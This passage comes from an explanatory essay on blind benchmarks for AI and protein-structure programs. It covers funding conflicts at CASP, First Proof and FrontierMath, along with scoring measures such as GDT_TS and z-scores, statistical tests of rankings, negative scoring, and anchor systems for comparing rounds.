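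CASP's grant ended on 31 May 2025. In early July, *Science* reported that the organisers had asked for a renewal the year before but had received no assurance that they would get it. The University of California, Davis, was covering the costs but expected its emergency money to run out on 8 August, and it had told the two researchers who run the programme that their jobs would end. Later that month, the news site STAT reported that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift of an undisclosed amount to support CASP for about a year. CASP17 went ahead in 2026.

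Other assessments have stopped, including the Drug Design Data Resource (D3R), which also depended on an NIH grant. D3R used unpublished data donated by drug companies to test methods of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. It held four main rounds, called Grand Challenges, the last in 2018 and 2019. CASP later took up part of the subject with its ligand category, but nobody can tell how much the methods improved during the several years in between.

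The drawback of DeepMind's gift is that the company has been CASP's most successful participant. An organiser who depends on a participant might choose targets that suit that participant's program, or describe its failures gently. There is little sign of either at CASP17. The organisers preferred targets that AlphaFold3 models badly, and because every score is public, it would be hard to favour anyone secretly.

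A more serious risk is that the money will stop. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. John Moult, CASP's co-founder, called the company's decision to move on "not surprising". A company that funds an assessment may lose interest in the field and stop paying just when only the hard problems remain.

### Money from the companies under test

FrontierMath shows that a sponsor can compromise a benchmark without influencing any judge. Epoch AI built it from hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so it needed no human judges. OpenAI paid for the problems and received most of the solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not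 know who was paying.

Epoch admitted in its reply that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. It also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. But that promise leaves other uses open, such as testing many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that scored highest by luck.

In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 and measured about 10%. The gap does not prove that OpenAI misused its access, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computing power. But it is bad for a benchmark that neither the critics nor OpenAI could show whether misuse had occurred.

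Epoch's main safeguard was a set of about 50 problems whose solutions it kept from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the other problems, something is wrong. But a set this small can reveal only large differences. For a model that solves around 40% of the problems, a difference of up to 15 percentage points between 50 withheld problems and 250 others could easily be due to chance. Withholding everything until the test, as CASP and First Proof do, is simpler and safer.

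First Proof takes money from the companies it tests but does not give them the problems in advance. It requested unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems it considered testing, and by June it had received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the donations help pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including a modest research grant to each referee. None of the donated money goes to the editors or the board of directors, and the foundation publishes its expenses. For the October round, First Proof also lists support from DARPA (the US military's research agency), Google.org and two philanthropic funds.

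The referees' pay comes partly from companies whose proofs they grade, and a critic could object to this. But the sums are small, and the referees get them whatever they decide. They also don't know which solution belongs to a donor, unless they recognise its style. The rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also helps, because each would protest if the organisers favoured another.

Rivalry between the donors offers no protection where their interests coincide. All three companies benefit if the public learns that the leading commercial models can do research mathematics. October's headline contrasted those models' success with the complete failure of the one system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, is not among the listed funders. The result is probably right, since reviewers found major errors in all of that system's solutions, and the solutions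 and reports are public. But a sceptic has to read the reports to be sure, and most people will read only the headline.

Donors could also influence a benchmark without asking for anything. An organiser who hopes for another donation may hesitate to introduce a category in which every commercial model fails, or to publish an embarrassing transcript. Such omissions do not show up in the referee reports. Organisers can make them less likely by collecting the money before they choose the problems, and by agreeing in writing to publish every result. Charging each company the same fee, and academic teams nothing, would keep the benchmark from depending on one generous donor.

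They could also pay the referees from a separate source. Thirty referees at $1,000 a day would cost $60,000 for a two-day meeting, less than a tenth of CASP's yearly grant from NIH. A foundation or public agency could pay for that, and company donations could go towards computing and travel for the people who write the problems. The benchmark would still depend on its donors, but no referee would receive money from a company whose proof they were grading.

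## Scoring answers and ranking systems

Once the assessors have judged the entries, the organisers have to turn the judgements into scores, and usually the scores into a ranking. Scoring is easier in CASP, where a computer can measure how far each part of a predicted protein structure lies from its correct position, than in mathematics, where a referee who finds a gap in a proof has to decide how much it matters.

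### How CASP scores a model

CASP's main measure is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program lays the computed structure over the measured one and compares the positions of one atom in each amino acid, the central carbon. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that are within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured positions, and does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. GDT_TS is the mean of the four percentages. If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 98) / 4 = 82.5.

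An atom less than 1 ångström off counts towards all four percentages, and one that is 5 ångströms off counts only towards the last. Beyond 8 ångströms, a larger error doesn't lower the score any further. GDT_TS is therefore less sensitive to large errors than the older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the square root of the average squared distance. Suppose a model places 90 of 100 amino acids within half an ångström, but the other ten form a loose tail that points the wrong way and ends up 30 ångströms off. The RMSD is about 9.5 ångströms, which looks like a failure, while GDT_TS is 90. For comparison, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that a GDT_TS of 90 usually went with an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms in CASP14.

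Assessors learn more from each target with a graded measure than with a pass or a fail. A model that scores above 50 usually has the right overall fold, so if CASP recorded only whether the fold was right, a model with 82.5 and a rival with 88 would both pass, and the target would not separate the two programs. By 2024 such a test would hardly have separated the top programs at all, because Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found no target whose fold the best models got wrong. They relied on a stricter version of the measure, GDT_HA, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 35% of the atoms in the example above are within half an ångström, its GDT_HA is about 67, which leaves more room for a better program to score higher.

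For years, CASP's organisers treated a score of about 90 as the practical ceiling because measured structures also contain errors. When they plotted the best score on each target against the target's difficulty, the trend line in every round before 2020 reached about 90 for the easiest targets. In 2020 it reached about 95, and the best models scored above 90 on roughly two thirds of the 96 evaluation units, so the earlier ceiling was partly due to the limits of the programs.

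When scores are close to the maximum, a lower score may not mean a worse model. Daniel Rigden, who assessed the refinement category that year, examined 105 amino acids in seven proteins where the best models disagreed with the measurement. He found that 64 of them lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. For one protein measured by NMR, the best computed structures fitted the raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did, so a program that reproduced the laboratory's structure exactly would have scored higher but been less accurate.

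### From scores to a ranking

Hard targets would dominate a simple average of GDT_TS over all targets, because scores vary most there. CASP's assessors therefore convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the average score of all groups on that target and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the groups' scores spread. If the average is 92 and the standard deviation is 2, a model with a score of 96 gets a z-score of 2. On a hard target with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 80 gives the same z-score.

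Standardising scores can make trivial differences count as much as important ones. On a target where nearly everyone scores about 95 and the standard deviation is half a point, scoring one point above the average gives a z-score of 2. A z-score also compares a group only with the others in the same round, so if every program improved by ten points, all the z-scores would stay the same.

Assessors also have to decide how much one very bad prediction should lower a group's score. In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues raised every z-score below −2 to −2, and gave −2 for a missing model. CASP's assessors have often raised all negative z-scores to 0 instead. This choice can change which group ranks first. Suppose group A gets a z-score of 1 on nine targets and −4 on the tenth, while group B gets 0.8 on all ten. If the scores are summed, B wins 8 to 7 when the minimum is −2, but A wins 9 to 8 when the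 minimum is 0.

| Lowest z-score allowed | Total for group A | Total for group B |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 8 |
| −2 | 7 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 | 8 |

A floor of 0 encourages groups to take risks, which made sense when most attempts at a hard protein failed and a rare success was valuable. Yuan and colleagues tried both floors and preferred −2, because it separated the groups better and because consistency matters more now that most models are good.

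Their final score combined the z-scores of nine measures. Three had a weight of one sixth: GDT_HA, the accuracy of the group's own estimates of where its model was wrong, and the model's usefulness for solving a structure from X-ray data. The other six had weights of an eighth or a sixteenth. These weights look arbitrary, but dropping any one measure hardly changed the ranking, because most of the measures are correlated. The exception was MolProbity, which checks whether a structure is physically plausible without comparing it to the measured one. A much higher weight for MolProbity would have reordered the groups, and the winners were fairly weak on it. A benchmark with several criteria should publish this kind of check so that readers can see whether the winner depends on the weights.

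### How reliable CASP's rankings are

A ranking puts somebody first even if all the entrants are equally good. Marti-Renom, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2002), in *Reliability of Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, examined how much of the ranking in CASP4, the 2000 round, could be luck. CASP4's comparative modelling category had only 14 targets. They analysed 107 methods and scored each model by a measure much like GDT_TS, with limits of 1, 2 and 3 ångströms.

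For each pair of methods, they calculated the difference in score on each protein that both had modelled. This paired comparison removes the effect of difficulty, since a hard protein is hard for both methods. If the average difference is D, the standard deviation of the differences is S and there are n proteins, the 95% margin of error is t × S / √n, where t is slightly above 2 for samples of this size. The difference is statistically significant if D exceeds the margin.

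The top eight methods differed by 1.3 percentage points on average, the standard deviation was 4.6, and two methods had an average of 12.7 proteins in common. These figures give a margin of about 2.8 points, more than twice the average difference. None of the eight was significantly better than another, and Marti-Renom and colleagues calculated that ranking them reliably would take an average of 47 more shared proteins. A published review had reported that one team kept its leading position in the category, but Marti-Renom and colleagues' test could not distinguish that team's method from 53 others.

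Establishing a larger difference takes far fewer targets. The researchers included an imaginary method that always matched the protein perfectly to the closest known structure. It led the top eight by an average of 12.3 points, with a standard deviation of 8.1. By the same formula, five proteins would have been enough to establish a lead of that size.

A small test can miss a real difference, so the results don't show that the 54 methods were equally good. Some of the significant differences may also be due to chance. The 107 methods form 5,671 pairs, and even if all the methods were equal, about 280 pairs would differ significantly in a test at the 95% level. Groups also chose which proteins to model, which made the rankings harder to interpret. The top method overall ranked anywhere from 1st to 22nd, depending on which other method's proteins the researchers used for the comparison. They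 recommended that every method attempt every target, and that automatic servers supplement CASP with continuous tests on hundreds of proteins.

Later researchers adopted the habit of testing differences between systems before ranking them. *Benchmarking consensus model quality assessment for protein fold recognition* (2007) compared programs that choose the best of many models, and warned that their order matters only where a paired test finds a difference. 3D-Jury was clearly ahead of all the others, but the gap between the next two, LEE and Pcons, could easily have been chance. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, a paper about methods used in CASP16, compared groups with the same kind of test on 58 proteins comprising 84 domains. That is many more than in 2000, although domains of the same protein are not fully independent evidence.

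Yuan and colleagues used the bootstrap to compare groups. They drew a random list of targets from the real one, allowing repeats, and recorded which of two groups did better on it. They repeated this 1,000 times. If one group wins in nearly all the samples, its lead doesn't depend on a few lucky targets. On the main set of targets, five entries were significantly ahead of the rest, three from Jianyi Yang's laboratory and two from the MULTICOM team. When all stages of the round were included, Yang's three entries were clearly ahead of all the others. CASP can now identify a leading laboratory with some confidence, but only because it has dozens of targets and a graded score on each.

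### How First Proof grades a proof

First Proof has ten problems and a coarser scale, which in June had four verdicts:

- Essentially flawless. Any remaining disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions. There are a few errors that the author could readily correct.
- Major revisions. The strategy may work, but its execution has a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- Reject. The strategy is not clearly salvageable.

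The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so the boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked where to draw it, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field had repaired the gap in the proof. The gap was minor if the referee would be confident enough not to check the repair. Abouzaid and colleagues treated bad writing like bad citations, so a correct and comprehensible proof could not fail because of it.

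This rule is sensible, but its results depend on the referee's confidence as well as on the proof. Partial credit also means less in mathematics than in structural biology. A model with 80% of its atoms in the right place may be good enough for a biologist interested in that part of the protein, whereas a proof with one unrepaired gap hasn't established its theorem, even if the rest is correct. Still, the finer verdicts contain information that the pass count omits. Of the three problems that no system solved in June, two had at least one solution in the "major revisions" class, and only the metric geometry problem had none.

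Other benchmarks divide the scale more finely. The experts in *QEDBench* could give a university-level proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. The 0.9 option lets a grader mark down a small slip without giving the proof the same score as one with a serious gap.

In October, First Proof scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution, averaging the scores of each solution's two or three referees. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more was a pass. Averaging is stricter than a majority vote. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, so the solution fails even though two of the three referees accepted it completely. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, which passes. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 on a problem about geodesic boundaries, so one of its seven passes may have depended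 on how severe a single referee was.

Separate scores also let readers apply their own standard. A journal editor would care how many solutions were both correct and properly cited, while a mathematician who only needs to know whether a lemma is true would care how many were correct. GPT-6 Astra had seven correct solutions, but First Proof reports that the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten, so between one and four were both correct and properly cited. ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions and seven with adequate citations, so six or seven had both.

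### What negative scoring rewards

In June a wrong proof carried no penalty, so it made sense to submit something for every problem. In October, First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is positive only if p is above one half, so the system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

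To do well under this rule, a system must estimate its own reliability realistically. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being right on each of five problems and a 20% chance on each of the other five. If it answers all ten, its expected score is 1, from 5.5 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. If it answers only the first five, its expected score is 4, from 4.5 right and 0.5 wrong. Organisers can demand more certainty by increasing the penalty. If a wrong answer scores −3, a system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

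CASP's rule has the opposite effect. A missing model gets −2, the same as the worst possible model, so a group should always submit something. The difference is reasonable because a computer can compare a bad model with the measurement in seconds, while a bad proof takes up an expert's afternoon, or longer if the mistake is well hidden. CASP also wants complete sets of entries because they make its comparisons more reliable. It instead rewards groups for knowing how accurate their models are, by giving weight to their own error estimates.

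Siege, Anthropic's workflow for Claude Opus 5.5, was the only system to withhold answers in October. It submitted nothing for five of the ten problems and received a 0 for each. The last column of this table counts every failed submission as −1. The referees' actual averages were often less extreme, so the column illustrates the rule and is not First Proof's official score.

| System | Passed | Failed | Withheld | Right minus wrong |
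|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege ranks behind MerLean, a harness that uses GPT-6 Astra, on the number of passes, but ahead of it on right answers minus wrong ones. A mathematician with limited time to check proofs might prefer Siege, because three of its five answers were right, compared with four of MerLean's ten. But First Proof's announcement led with the number of problems solved. On that measure, submitting its five withheld attempts could not have hurt Siege's rank and might have improved it. If organisers want systems to report when they haven't solved a problem, they have to put the score that subtracts wrong answers in the headline too.

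Organizers could also ask each system to submit its best attempt at every problem and state the probability that it is correct. Referees would then have to read the doubtful attempts that negative scoring is meant to spare them, but they could grade a random sample of these. The grades would show whether the proofs a system would otherwise withhold are wrong or correct.

### What nine out of ten can show

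Ten problems are a small sample. If we treat them as a random draw from a large stock of similar problems, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% confidence range for the share of that stock each system would solve. The range is about 60% to 98% for ProofCouncil (nine passes), 40% to 89% for GPT-6 Astra (seven), 17% to 69% for MerLean (four), 11% to 60% for Siege (three) and 0% to 28% for Humanize (none). These ranges understate the uncertainty about research mathematics in general, because First Proof did not draw its problems at random.

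The ranges for ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra overlap a great deal, but checking for overlap is a crude test when both systems faced the same problems. A paired comparison looks only at the problems that one system solved and the other missed. If the two systems were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either one. In the most favourable case for ProofCouncil, it would have solved everything GPT-6 Astra solved and two more. Two such problems would both favour the same system half the time, so the p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance) would be 0.5.

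The actual pattern was slightly less favourable. ProofCouncil's one failure was the problem about geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra passed, so the score on the problems that separated them was three to one. The same test compares ProofCouncil with the other systems:

| ProofCouncil against | Problems only ProofCouncil passed | Problems only the other passed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
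| MerLean | 5 or 6 | 0 or 1 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Siege | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Humanize | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |

Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. But five systems form ten pairs, and running ten tests makes a false alarm more likely. A common safeguard is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. Only ProofCouncil's lead over Humanize meets this threshold. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Humanize, seven to zero, has a p-value of 0.016. October's results therefore support the claim that Humanize, an open-weight system, was far behind the best, but they provide little evidence about the order of the rest.

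CASP's bootstrap leads to the same conclusion. If one repeatedly draws ten problems at random from October's ten, allowing repeats, ProofCouncil beats GPT-6 Astra in about 79% of the samples and ties or loses in the rest. The harness's extra checking is still good reason to expect it to do better than GPT-6 Astra alone, and it was also ahead in June, but the October count by itself can't establish that it is better.

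How many problems would be enough? Suppose the true success rates are 90% and 70%, and the organisers want an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the usual 0.05 level. If each system gets its own set of problems, the standard approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 59,

or about 60 problems per system. Giving both systems the same problems helps only if they tend to fail on the same ones. If the weaker system never solves a problem that the stronger one misses, just under 40 problems are enough. If they disagree as often as in October, on four problems in ten, it takes about 75.

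Sixty problems would need 180 referees instead of 30, and paying each referee $1,000 a day for a two-day meeting would cost $360,000. The organisers could learn more from ten problems by comparing graded scores instead of passes, as CASP does, though referees' scores are noisier than the distances CASP measures. They could also pool several rounds, but the systems change between rounds. Running each system several times would show how much its score varies by chance, but it would not make up for having few problems.

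Formal proofs remove most of the refereeing work. The *FrontierMath Erdős* test by Adamczewski and Bloom has 68 problems, and a computer checks the answers. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none. A two-to-zero result again gives a p-value of 0.5, so the 68 problems separated the best model from the others no better than ten problems had separated ProofCouncil from GPT-6 Astra. Problems that every system solves or every system fails add nothing to a comparison. An organiser who can include only a few problems should therefore choose ones that some current systems will probably solve and others will not.

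## Comparing one round with the next

First Proof's best system solved six problems in June and nine in October. The October problems were new, so some of the increase may come from easier problems instead of better systems. Every blind assessment has this difficulty because organisers can use each target only once, so they can't measure progress by repeating the old test.

A change in the mix of targets alone can raise the average score. Suppose protein programs score 90 on easy targets and 60 on hard ones. A round with 50 of each gives an average of 75. If laboratories offer 80 easy targets and 20 hard ones two years later, the average rises to 84 even though the programs haven't improved.

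### CASP's trend lines

CASP's organisers correct for the mix of targets by plotting the best GDT_TS score on each target against the target's difficulty. A target counts as more difficult the less it resembles proteins whose structures are already known. The organisers draw a trend line through each round's points and compare the lines at the same difficulty. In the example above, the second round would have more points at the easy end, but the two lines would coincide.

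A higher line still doesn't prove that somebody had a better idea. The public archive of structures grows between rounds, so a program that learns from it may improve just from having more data. The plotted score is also the best that any group achieved on each target, so a biologist who has to choose one program can't expect to match it. In 2024 the best single entry, Yang-Server, was slightly less accurate than this composite. A composite tends to rise when more groups enter, but that probably explains little of CASP's recent record, since the organisers counted 97 groups with 215 methods in 2020 and 110 groups with 200 methods in 2024.

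Changes in the rules can also make rounds hard to compare, which is another reason CASP's assessors, where possible, repeat the previous round's measures when they introduce new ones. The organisers did something similar in 2024, when they added a harder stage in which groups did not know the stoichiometry of protein clusters. Kryshtafovych and colleagues continued the comparison with earlier years by using the models that groups made after learning the stoichiometry.

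### The record from 2018 to 2026

In the early rounds, the trend line fell steeply as targets got harder. In 2018, deep learning raised it to above 60 even for the most difficult targets. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is correct, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues regard the 2018 results as already solving the problem, as biologists had classically defined it, for most targets.

In 2020 the line started at about 95 for the easiest targets and fell only to about 85 for the hardest. An increase of more than 20 points at the same difficulty can't be due to an easier set of proteins. Nearly all of the increase came from AlphaFold2, and another group had a better model on only four targets. AlphaFold2's model of ORF8, a protein of the coronavirus that causes Covid-19, scored 87 even though the protein had no detectable relative among the known structures.

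The other groups had improved too. The automatic servers of 2020, which did not include AlphaFold2, did about as well as the best entries of any kind in 2018. So within two years, other laboratories had built programs that roughly matched the earlier state of the art without human help, and some of these were open to the public.

Scores for single proteins have changed little since then. The best scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold3 had appeared between the two rounds. The share of evaluation units with a best score above 90 fell from about two thirds in 2020 to 61% (33 of 54) in 2024. This doesn't show that predictions got worse, because the difference amounts to about three units and the units had changed. In 2024, 42 of the 54 were whole proteins, while in 2020 the assessors had divided more of the proteins into parts.

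Predictions of protein complexes improved later. CASP scores them from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduce the contacts between chains, deducting points for both missing and incorrect contacts. Progress was small in 2020 and huge in 2022, when groups applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes. Scores rose again in 2024 by a smaller amount, to an average of around 0.8. The assessor found that the 2024 targets may have been slightly easier, which would account for some of the gain. The published comparison can't show how much, because it gives only the spread of scores in each round, without a trend line against difficulty.

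In the refinement category, which CASP has since closed, participants tried to improve on starting structures, and this baseline changed between rounds. Their gains became harder to see after 2018. One explanation is that the programs producing the starting structures had begun to include refinement steps, which left less to correct. The participants may have been getting better even as their measured improvement shrank. A benchmark that measures how much AI systems improve on the best published method would have the same problem.

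According to the first news from CASP17, the Chinese team in Mao and Yang's report ranked first in tasks that included single proteins and immune complexes. This shows that the team did better than its competitors in 2026, but not that anyone improved on the 2024 results. Judging progress requires the scores, which CASP scheduled for release one day before the conference.

Even the scores will need careful reading, because the organisers chose the 2026 categories for their difficulty. For immune complexes, the result to compare with is from 2024, when a group called kozakovvajda combined a physics-based method with large numbers of AlphaFold runs. Its result was impressive for the time, but it scored poorly on three of the eight targets. If the best group in 2026 scores poorly on a smaller share, that may be progress, provided the new complexes are about as hard as the old ones.

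### When a test stops separating systems

CASP's organisers wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau". A plateau means either that the methods have stopped improving or that the test can no longer detect their improvement. In the second case the test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates good systems because most of them reach its ceiling.

When scores for single proteins saturated, the source of the errors changed. Before 2020, the organisers could usually assume that a disagreement between a model and a measurement was due to an error in the model. With AlphaFold2 they had to check, and they found that the best scores were lower where the measurement was less precise. In the easiest class of targets, 90% of the structures came from high-quality X-ray data. Most of the hardest class came from poorer X-ray data, cryo-EM or NMR. The line's fall from 95 to 85 may therefore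 be due partly, or even mostly, to errors in the measurements.

One of the lowest scores in 2020 was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum, the whip a bacterium swims with. In the measured structure, 52 subunits fit tightly together, and part of each one's fold sits in its neighbour. The participants had no way to know about the neighbours and modelled a subunit on its own, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues don't count the disagreement as a failure of computation. By 2024 the models were so good that an assessor could use them to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

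A saturated test can still show where systems fail. In 2024, 18 of the 21 evaluation units with a best score below 90 came from proteins of 500 amino acids or more, so large proteins are still difficult. The top scores had barely moved, but there were fewer bad models than before. For a biologist studying one protein, a lower risk of a bad model may matter more than another point on the score of a good one.

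Some mathematics tests have saturated more completely. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench v1.1* (2026), which tests formal proofs, had four systems tied at 100% and at least four more at 99%. Accuracy no longer separates these systems, but cost does. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 100% at $0.56 a problem, while AlephProver cost $9.35 a problem for the same score. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 99% at $0.23 a problem. FrontierMath's hardest tier is also saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on it and describes this as the ceiling.

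### Running old systems on new targets

Organisers can replace saturated targets with harder ones, but then they can't compare the new scores with the old. They can restore the comparison by running an old system on the new targets. In 2024 CASP did this with ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2, the 2020 method. Because ColabFold and the newer methods were tested on the same proteins, easier targets could not explain any difference between them. AlphaFold3 had the same median score as ColabFold but a higher average, because ColabFold scored more than ten points lower on seven targets, three of them viral. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold3 is a modest improvement.

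TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a more systematic example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has organised it since 1992 to compare search programs. Participants receive a collection of documents and a new set of search requests, and human judges decide which of the documents the programs return are relevant. In the 1990s the developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, ran each year's version of their system on every year's test.

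The results form a grid, with a row for each version of the system and a column for each test. Comparing scores down a column shows how much the system improved on the same requests, and comparing them across a row shows how much the tests varied in difficulty. On the same requests, retrieval accuracy roughly doubled in TREC's first years.

In such a grid, the scores of old versions on new tests are more reliable than those of new versions on old tests. Nobody could have adjusted an old version to requests that didn't exist yet, but the developers of a new version have had time to study the old answers. The problem is worse for AI models, which may have those answers in their training data. Organisers of an AI benchmark should therefore run old systems on new problems, and treat the scores of new systems on old problems with suspicion.

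An anchor system is a method that is run again, unchanged, in each round. Suppose an anchor solves 40% of the problems in one round and 55% in the next, where a new system solves 70%. The new system's score is 30 points higher than the anchor's first score, but 15 of those points come from easier problems, because the anchor gained 15 points without changing. Only the other 15 are due to the new system.

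The first round may have had a better system than the anchor. If the best system in that round solved 50%, it was 10 points ahead of the anchor. The new system is 15 points ahead of the anchor, so the best performance has improved by about 5 points, although the headline figure rose by 20, from 50% to 70%.

This arithmetic assumes that problems that are easier for the anchor are also easier for the other systems, which is only roughly true. It also fails near the limits of the scale. If the anchor solved 95% of the problems, no new system could be more than 5 points ahead. In a round of ten problems, a 15-point rise is only one or two problems, and a second run of the same model might reverse it. Organisers whose anchor is inexpensive to run should run it several times and preferably have two or three anchors of different strength.

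### When an anchor fails

Using the anchor to screen problems can make it useless for comparing rounds. Suppose the second round in the example had 100 candidate problems, and the anchor could solve 55 of them while the new system could solve the same 55 and another 15. If the organisers discard every problem the anchor solves, 45 remain. The anchor solves none of these and the new system solves 15, or 33%. The new system's lead has grown from 15 points to 33, and the anchor's fall from 40% in the first round to zero makes the problems look far harder than the candidates were.

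CASP17 prefers targets that AlphaFold3 models badly, so AlphaFold3 is a poor anchor for comparing CASP17 with other rounds. AlphaFold2 would be only slightly better, since the two programs probably fail on many of the same proteins.

Another weakness of closed AI models is that the company can withdraw them, or change them without renaming them. An organiser who expects to lose an anchor can run it alongside its replacement for one round, then use the difference between their scores on the same problems to link earlier rounds to later ones. This isn't possible if the model disappears without warning.

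The organisers can keep a copy of an open-weight model for as long as they like. But the only open-weight system in First Proof's October round solved none of the ten problems. Because its score cannot go any lower, using it as an anchor might show that the next problems are easier but not that they are harder.

A model can also stay the same while the information available to it changes. If it can search the web, it will find papers in January that did not exist in October, so its score may rise even if the problems are equally hard. AlphaFold2 relies on databases of protein sequences, which grow every year. The organisers can turn off the anchor's web search or, for proteins, keep an old copy of the database.

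A fixed set of problems avoids the need for an anchor. Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same 68 open problems and the same budget, so they can compare a model from 2027 directly with one from 2026. But if somebody publishes a solution to a problem, later models may find it or learn it in training, and removing that problem would leave a slightly harder set. Fixed sets also contain mistakes that need correcting. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that Epoch AI made substantial corrections and removals between versions of FrontierMath, so two FrontierMath scores may not be comparable.

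### First Proof in June and October

First Proof changed a great deal between its second and third rounds.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Ten | Ten new ones |
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Condition for a pass | Editors' verdict of "minor revisions" or better | Average correctness score of at least 0.5 |
| Grading scale | Four verdicts, from "essentially flawless" to "reject" | Scores from −1 to 1 |
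| OpenAI's model | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| Main model in ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |

The organisers ran the systems under much the same conditions both times, but none of the October systems had run unchanged in June. ProofCouncil kept its name, but First Proof lists new versions of nearly all the models the system calls. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was available in both rounds. It would have been a poor basis for comparing the rounds, because the organisers had used it to screen the June problems.

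The changes probably did not all affect results in the same direction. The longer limit allowed harder problems. Penalties for wrong proofs could have led a system to leave problems unanswered, but ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model answered every problem in October, so neither lost passes that way. Partial answers were graded more strictly. Jiang and colleagues report that in October a proof explicitly presented as partial scored zero for correctness. In June, ProofCouncil passed the discrete probability problem with an answer that covered only some cases. Under October's rule that answer might have scored zero, which would have reduced ProofCouncil's June total from six to five.

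Reports of the June totals also disagree. According to First Proof, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. They solved nine and seven in October, which implies seven and five in June. But Schmitt and colleagues, who built ProofCouncil, count six and four. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for GPT-5.5 Pro.

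The disagreement almost certainly comes from problem 6, which ProofCouncil lost to server errors. In the editors' published verdicts, ProofCouncil has six passes and GPT-5.5 Pro has five. Schmitt and colleagues leave out problem 6, which lowers GPT-5.5 Pro's count to four and keeps ProofCouncil's at six. The October announcement appears to count problem 6 as a pass for ProofCouncil.

| June count | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro |
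|---|---|---|
| Editors' verdicts | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Schmitt and colleagues, without problem 6 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Implied by the October announcement | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Scientific American instead attributes its ranges to answers close to the boundary between a pass and a fail. That is possible, but the editors' explanations describe no dispute about whether either system's solutions should pass, and problem 6 accounts for both ranges exactly. The best figures for June are therefore the recorded ones, six for ProofCouncil and five for OpenAI's model. ProofCouncil improved by three problems and OpenAI's model by two. First Proof made ProofCouncil's improvement look smaller by crediting it with a seventh problem.

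Neither increase is large enough to rule out chance. If a system were equally likely to solve a problem in either round, a difference at least as large as the one between five and seven would occur about 65% of the time. For six and nine, the figure is about 30%. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two rounds into a single success rate, because the problems and the scoring both changed.

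Other evidence also suggests that the systems improved. GPT-6 Astra cost less than a third as much to run as GPT-5.5 Pro had in June, and still solved more problems under a limit that allowed longer proofs. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system in October, compared with seven in June. But October had five systems instead of four, which gave every problem another chance of being solved, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. It would be surprising if the models had not improved in four months, but the two rounds can't show by how much.

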